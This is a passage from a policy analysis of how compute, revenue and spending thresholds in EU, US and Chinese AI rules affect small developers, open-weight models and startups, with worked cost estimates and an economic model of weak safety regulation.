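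The exact threshold matters more for the MONITOR Act than for the other two, because the Act requires developers to get permission, not just file a report. A developer slightly above its threshold may have to keep a model off the market while officials decide whether to license it, whereas a reporting rule would require the developer to write a document.

### The White House exemption for open weights

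The Trump administration's criteria for which models to review do not depend on size. An executive order in June 2026 set up a voluntary review of advanced models before release, and officials met technology companies in August to discuss the details. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026), citing three unnamed sources, reports that the review would assess cybersecurity risks in the best models from American developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, but would exempt open-weight models. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) says that the exemption applies to open-weight models made by American companies and that the White House had no plans to publish the framework.

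The review covers closed incumbents but exempts any American company that publishes its model's weights, however capable the model is. If the review took a month, open-weight developers would gain a month on their closed competitors, which is close to the opposite of what critics of AI regulation fear.

The exemption had little effect in August because the strongest American open-weight models were well behind the closed ones. It would matter much more if an American company released an open-weight model at the frontier. The government would then review a closed model that its developer could still withdraw, but not an equally capable open-weight model that nobody could recall. A threshold based on capability would cover both, and a law could give the open-weight developer a different way to meet the same standard.

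The exemption gives Chinese developers little advantage over American ones, since a voluntary American review was never likely to include Moonshot. It is also unclear how voluntary the review still is for closed developers. Hashim and colleagues write that the MONITOR Act's approval requirement would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. They report that the White House's AI task force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

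### How many models and developers are above each line

Epoch AI's April 2024 list had 81 models trained with more than 10²³ FLOP, and by June 2025 it had counted more than 30 above 10²⁵. It also projected that about ten would exceed 10²⁶ by 2026. If that projection is roughly right, a 10²⁶ threshold exempts all but about one in 100,000 models on Hugging Face.

There are fewer developers than models because each leading company trains several. Khan and Ball and Ramakrishnan's estimates put between five and ten companies at the frontier. A legal threshold may not cover exactly those companies, since a developer that used 10²⁶ FLOP to train a mediocre model would still be covered.

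These counts are uncertain because the leading labs rarely publish their training compute. Epoch speculatively estimates that GPT-5 was trained with 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which would put even that model below the American threshold. If so, California's law would not have required a transparency report for it. OpenAI would still be a frontier developer if it had trained any other model above the threshold, and Epoch thinks GPT-4.5, released a few months earlier, probably exceeded it.

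Regulators rely on developers to say when they have crossed the threshold, because officials can only estimate how many chips a company used and for how long. The July FRONTIER Act would create a public register of developers, but only for the two upper tiers.

### Six developers under these rules

The table applies the thresholds to particular developers, which shows who is covered more clearly than the totals do. It includes the rules with published figures and the White House review as reported in August.

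| Developer | EU systemic-risk rules | State laws and June draft | July FRONTIER Act | White House review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University group training a 7-billion-parameter model | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt | Outside its focus |
| Startup fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter model | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt | Outside its focus |
| Z.ai, a mid-sized open-weight developer | Close to the line | Probably exempt | Probably exempt | Outside its focus |
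| Moonshot | Probably covered | Probably exempt | Probably exempt | Outside its focus |
| Nvidia | Covered for at least one model | Probably exempt | Probably exempt | Exempt for open-weight models |
| Anthropic | Covered | Covered, upper tier | Covered, top tier | Included |

The university group is exempt because training its model on 2 trillion tokens uses about 120 times less compute than the European threshold and 1,200 times less than the American one.

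A startup that fine-tunes someone else's model adds very little compute. Fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter model on a billion tokens of legal documents, for example, takes 4.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, one fifteen-thousandth of what the original developer used. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a general-purpose model becomes responsible for it as a developer only if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. The startup would need to train on about 5 trillion tokens to reach that point.

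The July FRONTIER Act is less clear about fine-tuning. It counts the original training run towards a model's total compute, so a fine-tuned copy of a model above 10²⁶ FLOP is itself a frontier model. A startup that made such a copy would be a frontier developer if it "has trained" the model using that much compute. The sensible reading is that the startup must have used the compute itself, which SB 53 states more explicitly. If a court read the bill the other way, every company that fine-tuned a very large open-weight model would have to produce transparency reports, but one added phrase would rule out that reading.

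Z.ai is small for the industry but makes excellent models. It trained GLM-5, the basis of its 2026 series, with about 40 billion active parameters on 28.5 trillion tokens. That comes to 6.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a fifteenth of the American threshold but more than two thirds of the European one. Extended reinforcement learning could put one of its later models over the European threshold.

Moonshot has probably crossed that threshold already. If Kimi K3 uses the same share of its 2.8 trillion parameters for each token as Kimi K2.5, about 90 billion are active, and training on 30 trillion tokens would take 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Moonshot would have needed about 185 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁶ FLOP. This estimate is rough, but Moonshot could have used five times as much compute and still be exempt in the United States.

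A compute threshold has little to do with a company's size, as Nvidia's case shows. Its Nemotron-4 340B, an open-weight model from 2024, took about 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, which is above the European threshold but below the American one. (Developers of models already on the EU market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.) Nvidia's annual revenue exceeds $100 billion, yet it has no obligations under the three state laws unless it has trained a much larger model. If it trained a model above 10²⁶ FLOP, the July FRONTIER Act would place it in the top tier, whereas a university that trained the same model would be in the lowest.

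Anthropic is in the top tier by any of these measures. Its annualised revenue is about 130 times the state threshold, and it has published a framework for complying with SB 53.

The exemption argument's second premise therefore holds up well in the United States for now. In a statement collected in *What They're Saying*, from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, praised the July bill for focusing on a handful of companies and being willing to "leave the rest of the ecosystem alone". That description is fair, because the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold exempts small developers and probably also the Chinese companies that make the best open-weight models.

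In Europe, a frontier threshold exempts small developers but not the leading open-weight ones. The EU's systemic-risk rules probably apply to Moonshot now and could soon apply to Z.ai, despite Z.ai's modest revenue. The same would be true of the MONITOR Act if its threshold were 10²⁵ FLOP. The consequences would be greater under that Act, because Moonshot would need a licence to release a model in the United States.

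### Compute, revenue or the whole company

Compute is the easiest of these tests to apply in advance. A developer chooses the size of its model and the amount of training data before it starts, so it can calculate its training compute and know which rules will apply. Revenue is harder to predict because it depends on how well the model sells. Compute is also hard to hide completely, since a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would occupy 20,000 H100 chips for nearly five months. The test's main weakness is that compute is a poor guide to how dangerous a model is and how much its developer can afford.

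Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in many AI startups, prefers a revenue threshold because revenue better measures whether a company can spread a fixed compliance cost over its customers. A startup that raised $200 million from investors and spent $140 million of it on a single training run would cross the American compute threshold with no sales and perhaps one lawyer. Under a rule based only on compute, it would have the same duties as OpenAI.

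The Future Society estimates that compliance for a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP costs about €1.4 million, which is roughly 0.3 percent of revenue for a company with $500 million in sales and 3 percent for one with $50 million. Companies near the $500 million threshold therefore have little reason to turn away customers to stay exempt, but some near the $50 million threshold might, so it makes sense to require less of companies there, as the June draft did.

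But revenue isn't directly connected to risk, and a developer can build a capable model before it earns any. Safe Superintelligence, a research company that investors valued at $32 billion in 2025, had no product on sale. The June draft would have exempted it even if it had trained the most capable model in the world. Andreessen Horowitz has invested in the company, though this doesn't refute the case for using revenue. Revenue also understates the importance of open-weight developers, because much of the money that customers spend on their models goes to hosting companies. A revenue test therefore gives these developers more room to grow, which is an advantage to people worried about competition but a defect to those worried about misuse.

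Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal to regulate whole companies, published by the Carnegie Endowment, avoids some of these problems if the test is spending. It would cover Safe Superintelligence if the company spent enough, and with a threshold of $1 billion a year it would exempt the startup with a single $140 million training run. Spending is also difficult to reduce through accounting changes, at least under the July FRONTIER Act's definition, which ignores how a company accounts for the money and includes spending by affiliated companies. A developer could get below the threshold by spending less on AI, but that would make it less competitive.

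The more important difference is how much a rule covers once a company is subject to it. A rule for models applies to each model above the threshold, while a rule for companies can also apply to smaller models, systems used only internally, and how well the company protects its research from theft. Under Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach, OpenAI's duties could extend to a small but capable model such as o1-mini. Under the July FRONTIER Act they would not, because a developer's safety framework has to cover only its frontier models, which excludes any model below 10²⁶ FLOP.

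Under the July bill, a developer must first cross the compute threshold, and its revenue and spending then determine how many duties it has. This protects small developers well, because a company has to meet every condition before the heavier duties apply. The startup with the $140 million training run would have to produce a transparency report and incident reports but would not need an auditor.

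A rule could instead cover any company that meets at least one of the conditions. With the same figures, it would cover Nvidia for its spending and the startup for its compute. It would also cover many companies that have revenue above $50 million but have never trained a model, so lawmakers would need to set a much higher revenue figure or leave revenue out. A narrower rule would avoid that problem by covering anyone who trains a model above 10²⁶ FLOP or spends $1 billion on AI over three years. It would reach companies such as Nvidia that can easily afford to comply, without adding duties for the university group or the startup that fine-tunes.

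## Where frontier thresholds fail small developers, and which risks they miss

American frontier thresholds exempt nearly every small developer today, but they can still hurt an exempt company. Its suppliers may release fewer models, or it may exceed a threshold itself in a few years as computing gets cheaper.

### Startups that build on larger models

Few startups train a model from scratch. Guido Appenzeller, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, says in *What Counts as an AI Startup?* that the firm's portfolio companies usually take an existing model and train it further. If a frontier-only rule led Moonshot or Amazon to keep its next model closed, startups the rule doesn't cover would lose a supplier.

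A startup could turn to a closed developer instead. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2025) describes such an arrangement. The startup uploads its data, the developer fine-tunes the model on its own computers, and the startup pays for the training and then for every use. The startup never receives the weights, so it cannot move the finished model to a cheaper host.

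*The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) cites one developer who said an hour of AI-assisted coding cost roughly $10 with a leading American model and under 50 cents with DeepSeek. At that ratio, a startup that pays $50,000 a year to run an open model would pay $1 million for a leading closed one.

Closed developers also sell cheaper models, which would reduce the added cost. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) reports that OpenAI's budget model, GPT-5.6 Luna, costs a fifth as much as GPT-5.5, the flagship released eleven weeks earlier, and beat it on seven of ten tests of professional and agentic work. At a fifth of the leading price, the startup would pay $200,000, still four times what it pays now. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) notes that few studies have measured the economic effects of advanced open-weight models, so nobody knows how much startups as a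 whole would lose.

Defenders of thresholds can reply that American law does not yet cover the leading open-weight models, so it gives their developers no reason to hold them back. That may change soon. Moonshot's Kimi K3 probably took about 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, and Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that frontier training compute grows fivefold a year. If Moonshot kept up that pace, its models would cross the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold around September 2027.

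The effect then depends on the duty. A transparency report that costs 0.3 percent as much as the training run is unlikely to stop a developer from releasing a model, but a licence requirement might, as might a shutdown duty that the developer cannot carry out.

Some regulation of model suppliers could help startups. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that companies that build on an open-weight model inherit its flaws. A startup with seven employees has little chance of finding a hidden weakness in a trillion-parameter model. If the original developer tested for such weaknesses, hundreds of these companies would not each have to look for them.

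### How a fixed compute line ages

Epoch AI estimates that a dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49 percent more performance each year since 2023, after inflation. Renting enough chips for 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $140 million at $2 per chip-hour. If the trend continues, the cost after t years will be

$140 million / 1.49ᵗ

That gives $42 million after three years and $19 million after five. The estimated growth rate ranges from 36 to 66 percent, so the five-year figure could be anywhere from $30 million down to $11 million. By the early 2030s, a well-funded startup could cross a threshold that lawmakers set for the world's largest companies.

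Appenzeller calls any fixed compute threshold "a time bomb", pointing out that AI chips became a thousand times faster in ten years, and expects that hobbyists will eventually be able to train models above it at home. But newer chips also cost more. Epoch AI calculates that Nvidia's GB300 offers about 37 times as much performance per dollar as its P100 did in 2016. A single H100 would need about 8,000 years to perform 10²⁶ operations at 40 percent of its theoretical speed. After ten more years of progress at the current rate, a chip costing the same would still need about 150 years.

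Prices do not fall steadily either. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that the price of renting an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026 because demand exceeded supply. That increase raised the cost of reaching 10²⁶ FLOP on H100s from about $119 million to $165 million.

The number of models above the line will probably grow quickly all the same. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, projected the total computing power available for AI, estimated the share that would go to training, and divided it among models of different sizes in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. Their forecasts count notable models worldwide:

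| Threshold | End of 2026 | End of 2028 | 90% range for 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 77 | 165 | 103 to 306 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 24 | 81 | 45 to 148 |

The method reproduced the counts for 2020 to 2023 within its margins of error, but it had used data from those years. The forecast counts models, not companies, so it is a stronger warning about regulators' workload than about startups.

### Staying just below the line

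A threshold can also discourage growth. Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen found that unusually many French firms stayed just below 50 employees, the point at which extra labour rules begin.

A simple calculation shows which AI companies would have a reason to do the same. Suppose a company keeps a share m of each extra dollar of revenue as profit, and crossing a revenue threshold T costs it K a year. If its revenue would otherwise be R, it gains by turning customers away when

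m(R − T) < K

With a profit share of 20 percent and a compliance bill of $1.5 million, this holds for companies that would otherwise earn between $500 million and $507.5 million. With a $50 million threshold, the range would be $50 million to $57.5 million, which is much wider relative to the company's size. A company growing 5 percent a month would pass through the first range in about nine days and the second in about three months, so neither is likely to hold back a fast-growing startup for long.

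a16z worries that such startups will acquire duties before they have the staff to perform them. It mentions a company that reached annualised revenue of $500 million in about 15 months with few employees, and says California's law would put it in the same category as Google. That is true only if the company has also trained a model above 10²⁶ FLOP. If it grew by building on other companies' models, the law requires nothing of it.

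Compute thresholds are easier to avoid. In *Bigger Might Not Be Better*, van der Geest (2025) warns that developers may deliberately design models to stay below them. A developer planning a run of 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP could stay under a 10²⁶ threshold by stopping about 10 percent early, giving up roughly as much compute as the frontier gains in three weeks. The model would be almost as capable but would have gone through none of the required checks.

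### Deciding which compute to count

A law that refers only to "training compute" leaves it unclear whether distillation, the use of models to write synthetic training data, and abandoned training runs count. In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher".

Suppose a large developer uses 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train a teacher model, 10²⁵ to generate synthetic data, 1.5 × 10²⁵ on abandoned runs and 5 × 10²⁴ to train the student model it sells.

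| What the regulator counts | Total FLOP | Above 10²⁵? | Above 10²⁶? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final training run | 5 × 10²⁴ | No | No |
| Final run and synthetic data | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |
| Everything, including the teacher and abandoned runs | 1.1 × 10²⁶ | Yes | Yes |

In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) favour counting all cost and compute except what is used purely to reduce risks to society. They cite DeepSeek-V3, whose developer reported direct costs below $6 million. That figure left out R1, the stronger model from which V3 had learned. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, had recommended leaving out abandoned runs, but Casper and colleagues consider that exclusion a loophole.

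Harned, in *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, suggests that a developer could train a teacher model above the European threshold, never offer it in Europe, and sell only a student model distilled from it there. Harned also describes researchers who combined six openly available models into a system that beat GPT-4o on one benchmark. No component used close to 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute, and the combined system was never trained as a whole.

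Startups that build on a downloaded model may not know how much compute went into it, because its developer may never have published the figure. Appenzeller says a startup then cannot calculate the compute total that determines its legal duties. Casper and colleagues would exclude the compute used to make open models that a developer gets free from someone else. Regulators could still count the compute for a model that the same developer had published within the past six months, so nobody could avoid the threshold by releasing a half-finished model and then completing it.

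With that exemption, most startups would not need precise accounts of their training compute. A company that spends $1 million on training gets about 7 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly 1/140 of the American threshold, so no plausible dispute over abandoned runs would put it over. But the exemption would also let a company make a very capable open model more dangerous with a little extra training and count almost no compute toward the threshold.

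New York's RAISE Act originally covered distilled models, but amendments in March 2026 removed them, as Maldonado recounts in *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*. The change made the law simpler by sparing developers a difficult calculation, but it left capable distilled models outside the law if their own training used little compute.

### How frontier abilities reach smaller models

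The main case for rules below the frontier is that yesterday's frontier abilities keep appearing in cheaper models. Epoch AI's capability index, combined with its estimates of training compute, shows how weak the connection between the two has become:

| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Capability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 126 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 142 |
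| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ (speculative) | 147 |
| gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | 4.9 × 10²⁴ | 141 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 146 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148 |

Half a year after Grok 4, Kimi K2.5 roughly matched it with about 86 times less compute, if the estimate of Grok 4's compute is right. Kimi K2.5 falls below the European threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, but the original GPT-4, which scores 22 points lower, exceeds it. A regulator using only that threshold would examine GPT-4 and overlook the more capable Kimi K2.5.

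Researchers disagree widely about how fast the compute needed for a given capability falls. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates ranging from a factor of 3 to a factor of 60 each year. A developer could match today's 10²⁶ FLOP model with 10²⁵ FLOP in about two years at the slow end, or seven months at the fast end. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, also finds that existing estimates differ by an order of magnitude.

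Evidence from prices is closer to the slow end. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of achieving a given benchmark score falls five- to tenfold a year, with better algorithms accounting for about a threefold fall. The paper measured the cost of running models, which can fall faster or slower than the cost of training them.

Very small models may benefit less from these improvements. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates that a decade of better algorithms made large-scale training thousands of times more efficient, but may have made training runs of 10¹⁶ FLOP only about twenty times more efficient. Those runs use far less compute than any model discussed here, so the finding gives little reason to think that a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP would also benefit less.

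Capable models also need less equipment to run than they used to. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that a gaming graphics card costing under $2,500 could run models as good as frontier models from 6 to 12 months earlier. It cautioned that developers often tune small models to particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be longer.

Dangerous skills are spreading too. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) reports that AISI estimated open models trailed by six to ten months in cyberattack skills in 2025, and by four to seven months in July 2026. In October Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned newly published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks on six releases before users received the fixes, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per attack. Z.ai, which makes GLM-5.3, is probably exempt from the American thresholds.

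Before publishing gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI tested the model's practical knowledge of biology laboratory work. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model, although its training compute was half the European threshold and a twentieth of the American one. The result shows that neither threshold separates models with this knowledge from models without it. It does not show that the model was dangerous, because answering questions about laboratory problems is much easier than making a weapon.

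A frontier-only rule therefore cannot keep an ability out of smaller models for long, but it can provide a warning. If a closed developer had to report that its newest model could write such browser attacks, software companies would have several months to speed up their updates before anyone could download a model with the same skill, though the warning would help only if someone used that time.

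### Specialised models and everyday harms

Some models could be dangerous without ever being near the frontier. Models trained on DNA or protein sequences, for example, can help design medicines or, potentially, pathogens. As van der Geest notes, the Biden administration's 2023 executive order set a threshold of 10²³ FLOP for such models, a thousand times lower than its general threshold. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

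Training a model with 10²³ FLOP costs about $140,000 at $2 per chip-hour, so a threshold at that level for biology models would cover university laboratories. There is a real safety case for regulating small developers of these models, but it applies only to biology and doesn't justify regulating a language model of the same size that summarises contracts.

Ordinary harms depend even less on a model's size. Van der Geest describes how the Dutch tax agency used a simple algorithm to look for benefits fraud, partly based on dual nationality and income. The agency wrongly pursued families for debts, and some of those accused killed themselves. A scammer needs only a model that can write fluent messages, and small models have been able to do that for years.

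These cases show that a compute threshold is the wrong tool for preventing discrimination and fraud, but lowering it to zero would not fix the problem. The Dutch harm came from the data the agency chose and how it used the results, so a safety test of the underlying model could easily have missed it. Maldonado observes that Colorado, Illinois and California have separate rules on how organisations use automated decisions. Such rules can apply to a tax agency whatever software it uses, without requiring anything from a student who publishes a small model.

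### When weak rules for startups backfire

Regulating how AI is used puts the duty on the startup or other business that adapts a model, and weak rules of this kind can make products less safe. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows how this can happen, using an economic model with two companies. A general developer builds an AI model, and a specialist adapts it into a product. They share the revenue, which rises with safety because customers will pay more for a safer product.

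The general developer moves first and brings safety to β₀. The specialist then raises it to β₁. With the simplest numbers, their profits are

general developer: δβ₁ − β₀²

specialist: (1 − δ)β₁ − (β₁ − β₀)²

where δ is the general developer's share of revenue. The squared terms are the costs of safety work, and they mean that each further improvement costs more than the last. Two companies that each do half the work therefore spend less than one company doing all of it.

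Without regulation, the general developer brings safety to δ/2 and the specialist adds (1 − δ)/2, for a total of 0.5. Suppose they split revenue equally and a regulator then requires finished products to reach 0.49, which they already exceed. The general developer can now do no safety work, knowing that the law forces the specialist to reach 0.49 alone. The specialist does so because it still makes a tiny profit.

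The formulas give these results for four kinds of rule:

| Minimum safety required | Final safety | General developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.49 from the specialist | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 0.5 from the general developer | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.313 |
| 0.5 from the general developer and 1 from the specialist | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

The rule for specialists barely lowers safety but eliminates nearly all of the specialist's profit. The general developer gains less than a third of what the specialist loses, because safety work costs more in total when one company does all of it. A weaker requirement of 0.38 would lower safety further, to 0.38. Laufer and colleagues prove that whenever each company gets a share of the revenue, some weak rule of this kind backfires.

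The specialist's loss depends more on the contract. If the two companies could renegotiate their split after the rule passed, and bargained as equals, each would earn 0.125. That is less than either would earn without regulation, so the general developer would have no reason to want the rule. A startup buying access at a fixed price is probably in a weaker position than a specialist that can renegotiate as an equal.

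A rule for the general developer alone resembles a frontier-only rule, and in this example it raises the specialist's profit by two thirds. That supports the argument for exempting startups, because the specialist benefits from safety work that its supplier must do. Regulating both companies produces the safest product and leaves each better off than no regulation would. Each would gain if both did more safety work, but neither can trust the other to do its part without a law.

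Laufer and colleagues leave out fixed compliance costs and competition between general developers, which matter most for entrenchment. If a rule led the only open-weight supplier to withdraw, the specialist would earn nothing. The result also depends on customers paying for safety, which is plausible for a medical product but less so for protection against pandemics. Their analysis still gives lawmakers a reason to be wary of moving every duty from model makers to the businesses that use their models, which Andreessen Horowitz recommends to protect startups.

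### Updating a threshold

Regulators could update thresholds regularly to keep them from becoming outdated. Maldonado notes that the European Commission can already amend its threshold to reflect better chips and algorithms, while California's law requires only an annual reassessment. But people worried about startups and people worried about safety would move the threshold in opposite directions.

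This calculation uses a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP and three years of change at current rates. For algorithms, it uses the slowest estimate, a threefold improvement each year.

| What the update keeps constant | Threshold after three years | Cost of reaching it |
|---|---|---|
| The number itself | 10²⁶ FLOP | $42 million |
| The cost of crossing it | 3.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP | $140 million |
| The capability of a model at the line | 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP | $1.6 million |
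| The distance from the largest models | 1.25 × 10²⁸ FLOP | $5.3 billion |

A threshold set at a constant training cost protects startups but exempts increasingly capable models. If the threshold instead tracks a constant level of capability, it comes to cover companies that can spend $1.6 million on training, including many startups. This trade-off is worse if algorithms improve faster than threefold a year. *The Closing Window* warns that regulating by compute could become infeasible if a consumer graphics card were eventually enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

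A threshold tied to the largest existing model would give regulators a steady workload, so they could plan their staffing. Kumar and Manning forecast that a rule covering models within a factor of ten of the largest would catch about 14 to 16 new models each year through 2028. Small developers would stay exempt unless their models came within that range.

The drawback is that frontier duties can stop applying to a model that is no safer than before. If the largest run grew from 5 × 10²⁶ to 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in a year, the threshold would rise from 5 × 10²⁵ to 2.5 × 10²⁶. A developer could then train a 10²⁶ FLOP model without the frontier duties that would have applied a year earlier. Developers would also need to know the threshold before starting a run that lasts months, so the law should apply the threshold in force when training begins.

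A threshold that combines compute with revenue spares startups, but it also lightens or removes the duties of a capable developer with no sales. Lawmakers could also give companies a year after crossing the revenue line to arrange audits. The delay would help a startup whose revenue had grown faster than its staff, but the company would go without outside scrutiny for that year. Casper and colleagues prefer separate triggers for compute and cost, so that a developer cannot avoid regulation by replacing computer-generated data with expensive human work.

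### Capability triggers, registration and safe harbours

Maldonado wants Congress to have CAISI develop a definition based on dangerous capabilities and update it regularly. This would handle small, dangerous models and large, harmless ones better than any compute threshold. But it would be hard to find the dangerous models without paying for a full evaluation of every model.

A cheap automated test could reduce the number of models that need expert evaluation. Suppose 1,000 new models appear in a year and five have a dangerous skill. The Future Society puts the cost of an external evaluation at about €101,000, so evaluating all of them would cost about €101 million. If the automated test caught all five and wrongly flagged 2 percent of the rest, experts would need to evaluate only 25 models, for about €2.5 million. Real tests will miss some dangerous models, especially if a user can bring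 out the skill with a little fine-tuning.

Checking a model's training compute costs less than testing it, so regulators can use compute to decide which models to test. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) discusses supplementing a general compute threshold with capability evaluations and separate thresholds for particular fields. A regulator might test general models only above 10²⁴ FLOP and biology models only above 10²³, which would spare nearly all hobbyists. If the government paid for the first test, a small developer would not have to pay to prove it was exempt.

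A law could require light registration for models below any testing threshold, perhaps covering the developer's contact details, the base model and the intended use. An authority that found a serious flaw in a popular model could then trace its derivatives and warn their developers. Registration would take each developer little time, but the combined time would be large. *Beyond the Binary* counts more than 200,000 text-generation models on Hugging Face, and if each took an hour to register, the work would occupy about 110 people for a year.

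Hosting sites could collect the same details when somebody uploads a model, which would take a few minutes. They can also remove dangerous models, which the *International AI Safety Report* describes as a significant barrier to casual misuse. Neither step would stop a determined criminal, who can share files privately and has no reason to register. Heavy fines for missing or mistaken entries would make publishing legally risky, and some volunteers would stop.

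A legal safe harbour could shield a startup that fine-tunes a model from liability for flaws in the original, provided that the startup kept the original safeguards and passed a standard test for its own use. That would give a small company a fixed list of tasks instead of an open-ended legal risk. But it would also leave victims without compensation if the original developer were abroad or bankrupt, unless the law required insurance or set up a fund, which developers or taxpayers would have to pay for.

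## What happened where rules covered nearly all models

Several governments have applied AI rules to developers far below the frontier. China requires companies to file public AI services before launch, whatever the size of the model. India briefly asked companies to get government permission before putting untested models online. The European Union places documentation and copyright duties on developers of models that cost as little as $140,000 to train, and Colorado wrote a law on automated decisions with no model threshold.

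### China's filing rule for public services

China's Interim Measures for generative AI took effect on 15 August 2023. They apply to anyone who offers generated text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China, with no threshold for compute, revenue or staff. They do not cover research and products that are not offered to the public.

Article 17, which ChinaTalk's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* reproduces, requires a security assessment and a filing from services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". The law firm Covington (2023) notes that the definition is broad and that both steps must come before launch. In practice, nearly any public chatbot qualifies. The procedure has four main steps:

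1. The company checks its training data and tests its model against a government security standard.
2. It files its algorithm with the national regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China.
3. It files the service itself with the regulator's provincial office. Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity 2026*, call the combination of these two steps "dual filing".
4. Once officials accept the filing, the company can launch, and it must display the model's name and filing number.

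This is licensing in all but name, since the company cannot launch until officials are satisfied.

The security standard creates a fixed compliance cost. A 2023 draft, described in Geopolitechs' *China further clarifies security requirement for GAI service providers*, listed 31 risks and a requirement to reject any source of training data with more than 5 percent illegal or inappropriate content. The version that took effect in 2024 also requires at least 2,000 test questions and a manual check of 4,000 randomly chosen training samples. At five minutes per sample, the manual check would take one person about two months, regardless of how many users the service has. Many of the risks concern political content, so part of this work has little to do with safety as other countries understand it.

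Applications that simply call a model that has already completed the process need only a lighter registration with local officials.

The number of approved generative AI services in China has grown quickly. The early figures below come from Cui's *Number of generative AI services developed in China surges* (2025), the 2025 figure from MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), and the latest from the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026).

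| Date | Services with a completed national filing |
|---|---|
| December 2023 | 64 |
| August 2024 | 188 |
| December 2024 | 302 |
| December 2025 | 748 |
| October 2026 | 1,245 |

Officials accepted about 37 filings a month in 2025 and 50 a month in the first ten months of 2026. Another 955 applications had completed the lighter registration by the end of October.

The first companies approved, in August 2023, included the startups Zhipu (now Z.ai), MiniMax and Baichuan as well as the much larger Baidu and ByteDance. Baichuan was only four months old, although its founder, Wang Xiaochuan, had previously run a search engine company and was not a typical newcomer. The latest group of 133 services includes three that run on phones, so the rule also covers small models.

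The regulator publishes approvals but not refusals or abandoned applications, so the success rate is unknown. An applicant's location may matter too. The Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide in Both AI Model Registration Quantity* (2026) reports that the capital accounts for 30 percent of filed models. According to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026), Beijing gives applicants one-on-one guidance, which has cut the average filing time to two months. A startup in a city without that help may wait longer.

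People have kept starting AI companies in China despite the filing requirement. MLex's *China's generative AI startups rise 28% in first half of 2026* reports 55,000 new generative AI companies in six months, about 25 times the number of services and applications that had ever completed either procedure. Most presumably sell to businesses, have not launched a public product, or do something that needs no filing. The figure does not measure how many more would have started without the rule, or how many will survive.

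### Publishing weights in China

Publishing weights does not appear to trigger the filing duty by itself. The Measures cover services that provide generated content to the public, and weights generate nothing until someone runs them. If DeepSeek uploads a model and another company uses it to run a chatbot for the Chinese public, the second company provides the service. DeepSeek still has to file for its own chatbot.

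The Chinese rule puts the burden on whoever runs the service, so it avoids imposing duties that developers of open-weight models cannot perform. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, points out that the government could certainly stop Chinese companies from releasing weights, "whether through legal or other means". So far it has chosen not to, but developers cannot count on that being permanent.

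The rule may still favour incumbents over startups that adapt open-weight models. A startup that calls Alibaba's filed model only has to register locally, while one that fine-tunes an open-weight model and hosts it for the public probably needs the full assessment, because it is no longer just calling a filed model. This gives startups a reason to call Alibaba's model instead. Registrations rose by 120 percent in the first ten months of 2026, while full filings rose by 66 percent. This fits the explanation, but many startups would call a filed model anyway because it is easier.

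Chinese courts may add to the risk of adapting a model. Just Security describes a case in which a court held that a company offering a modified open model had a duty of care over what users generated with it. Modifying a model and selling access to it were factors that could turn a neutral technology provider into a contributor to copyright infringement.

### Why China is imperfect counter-evidence

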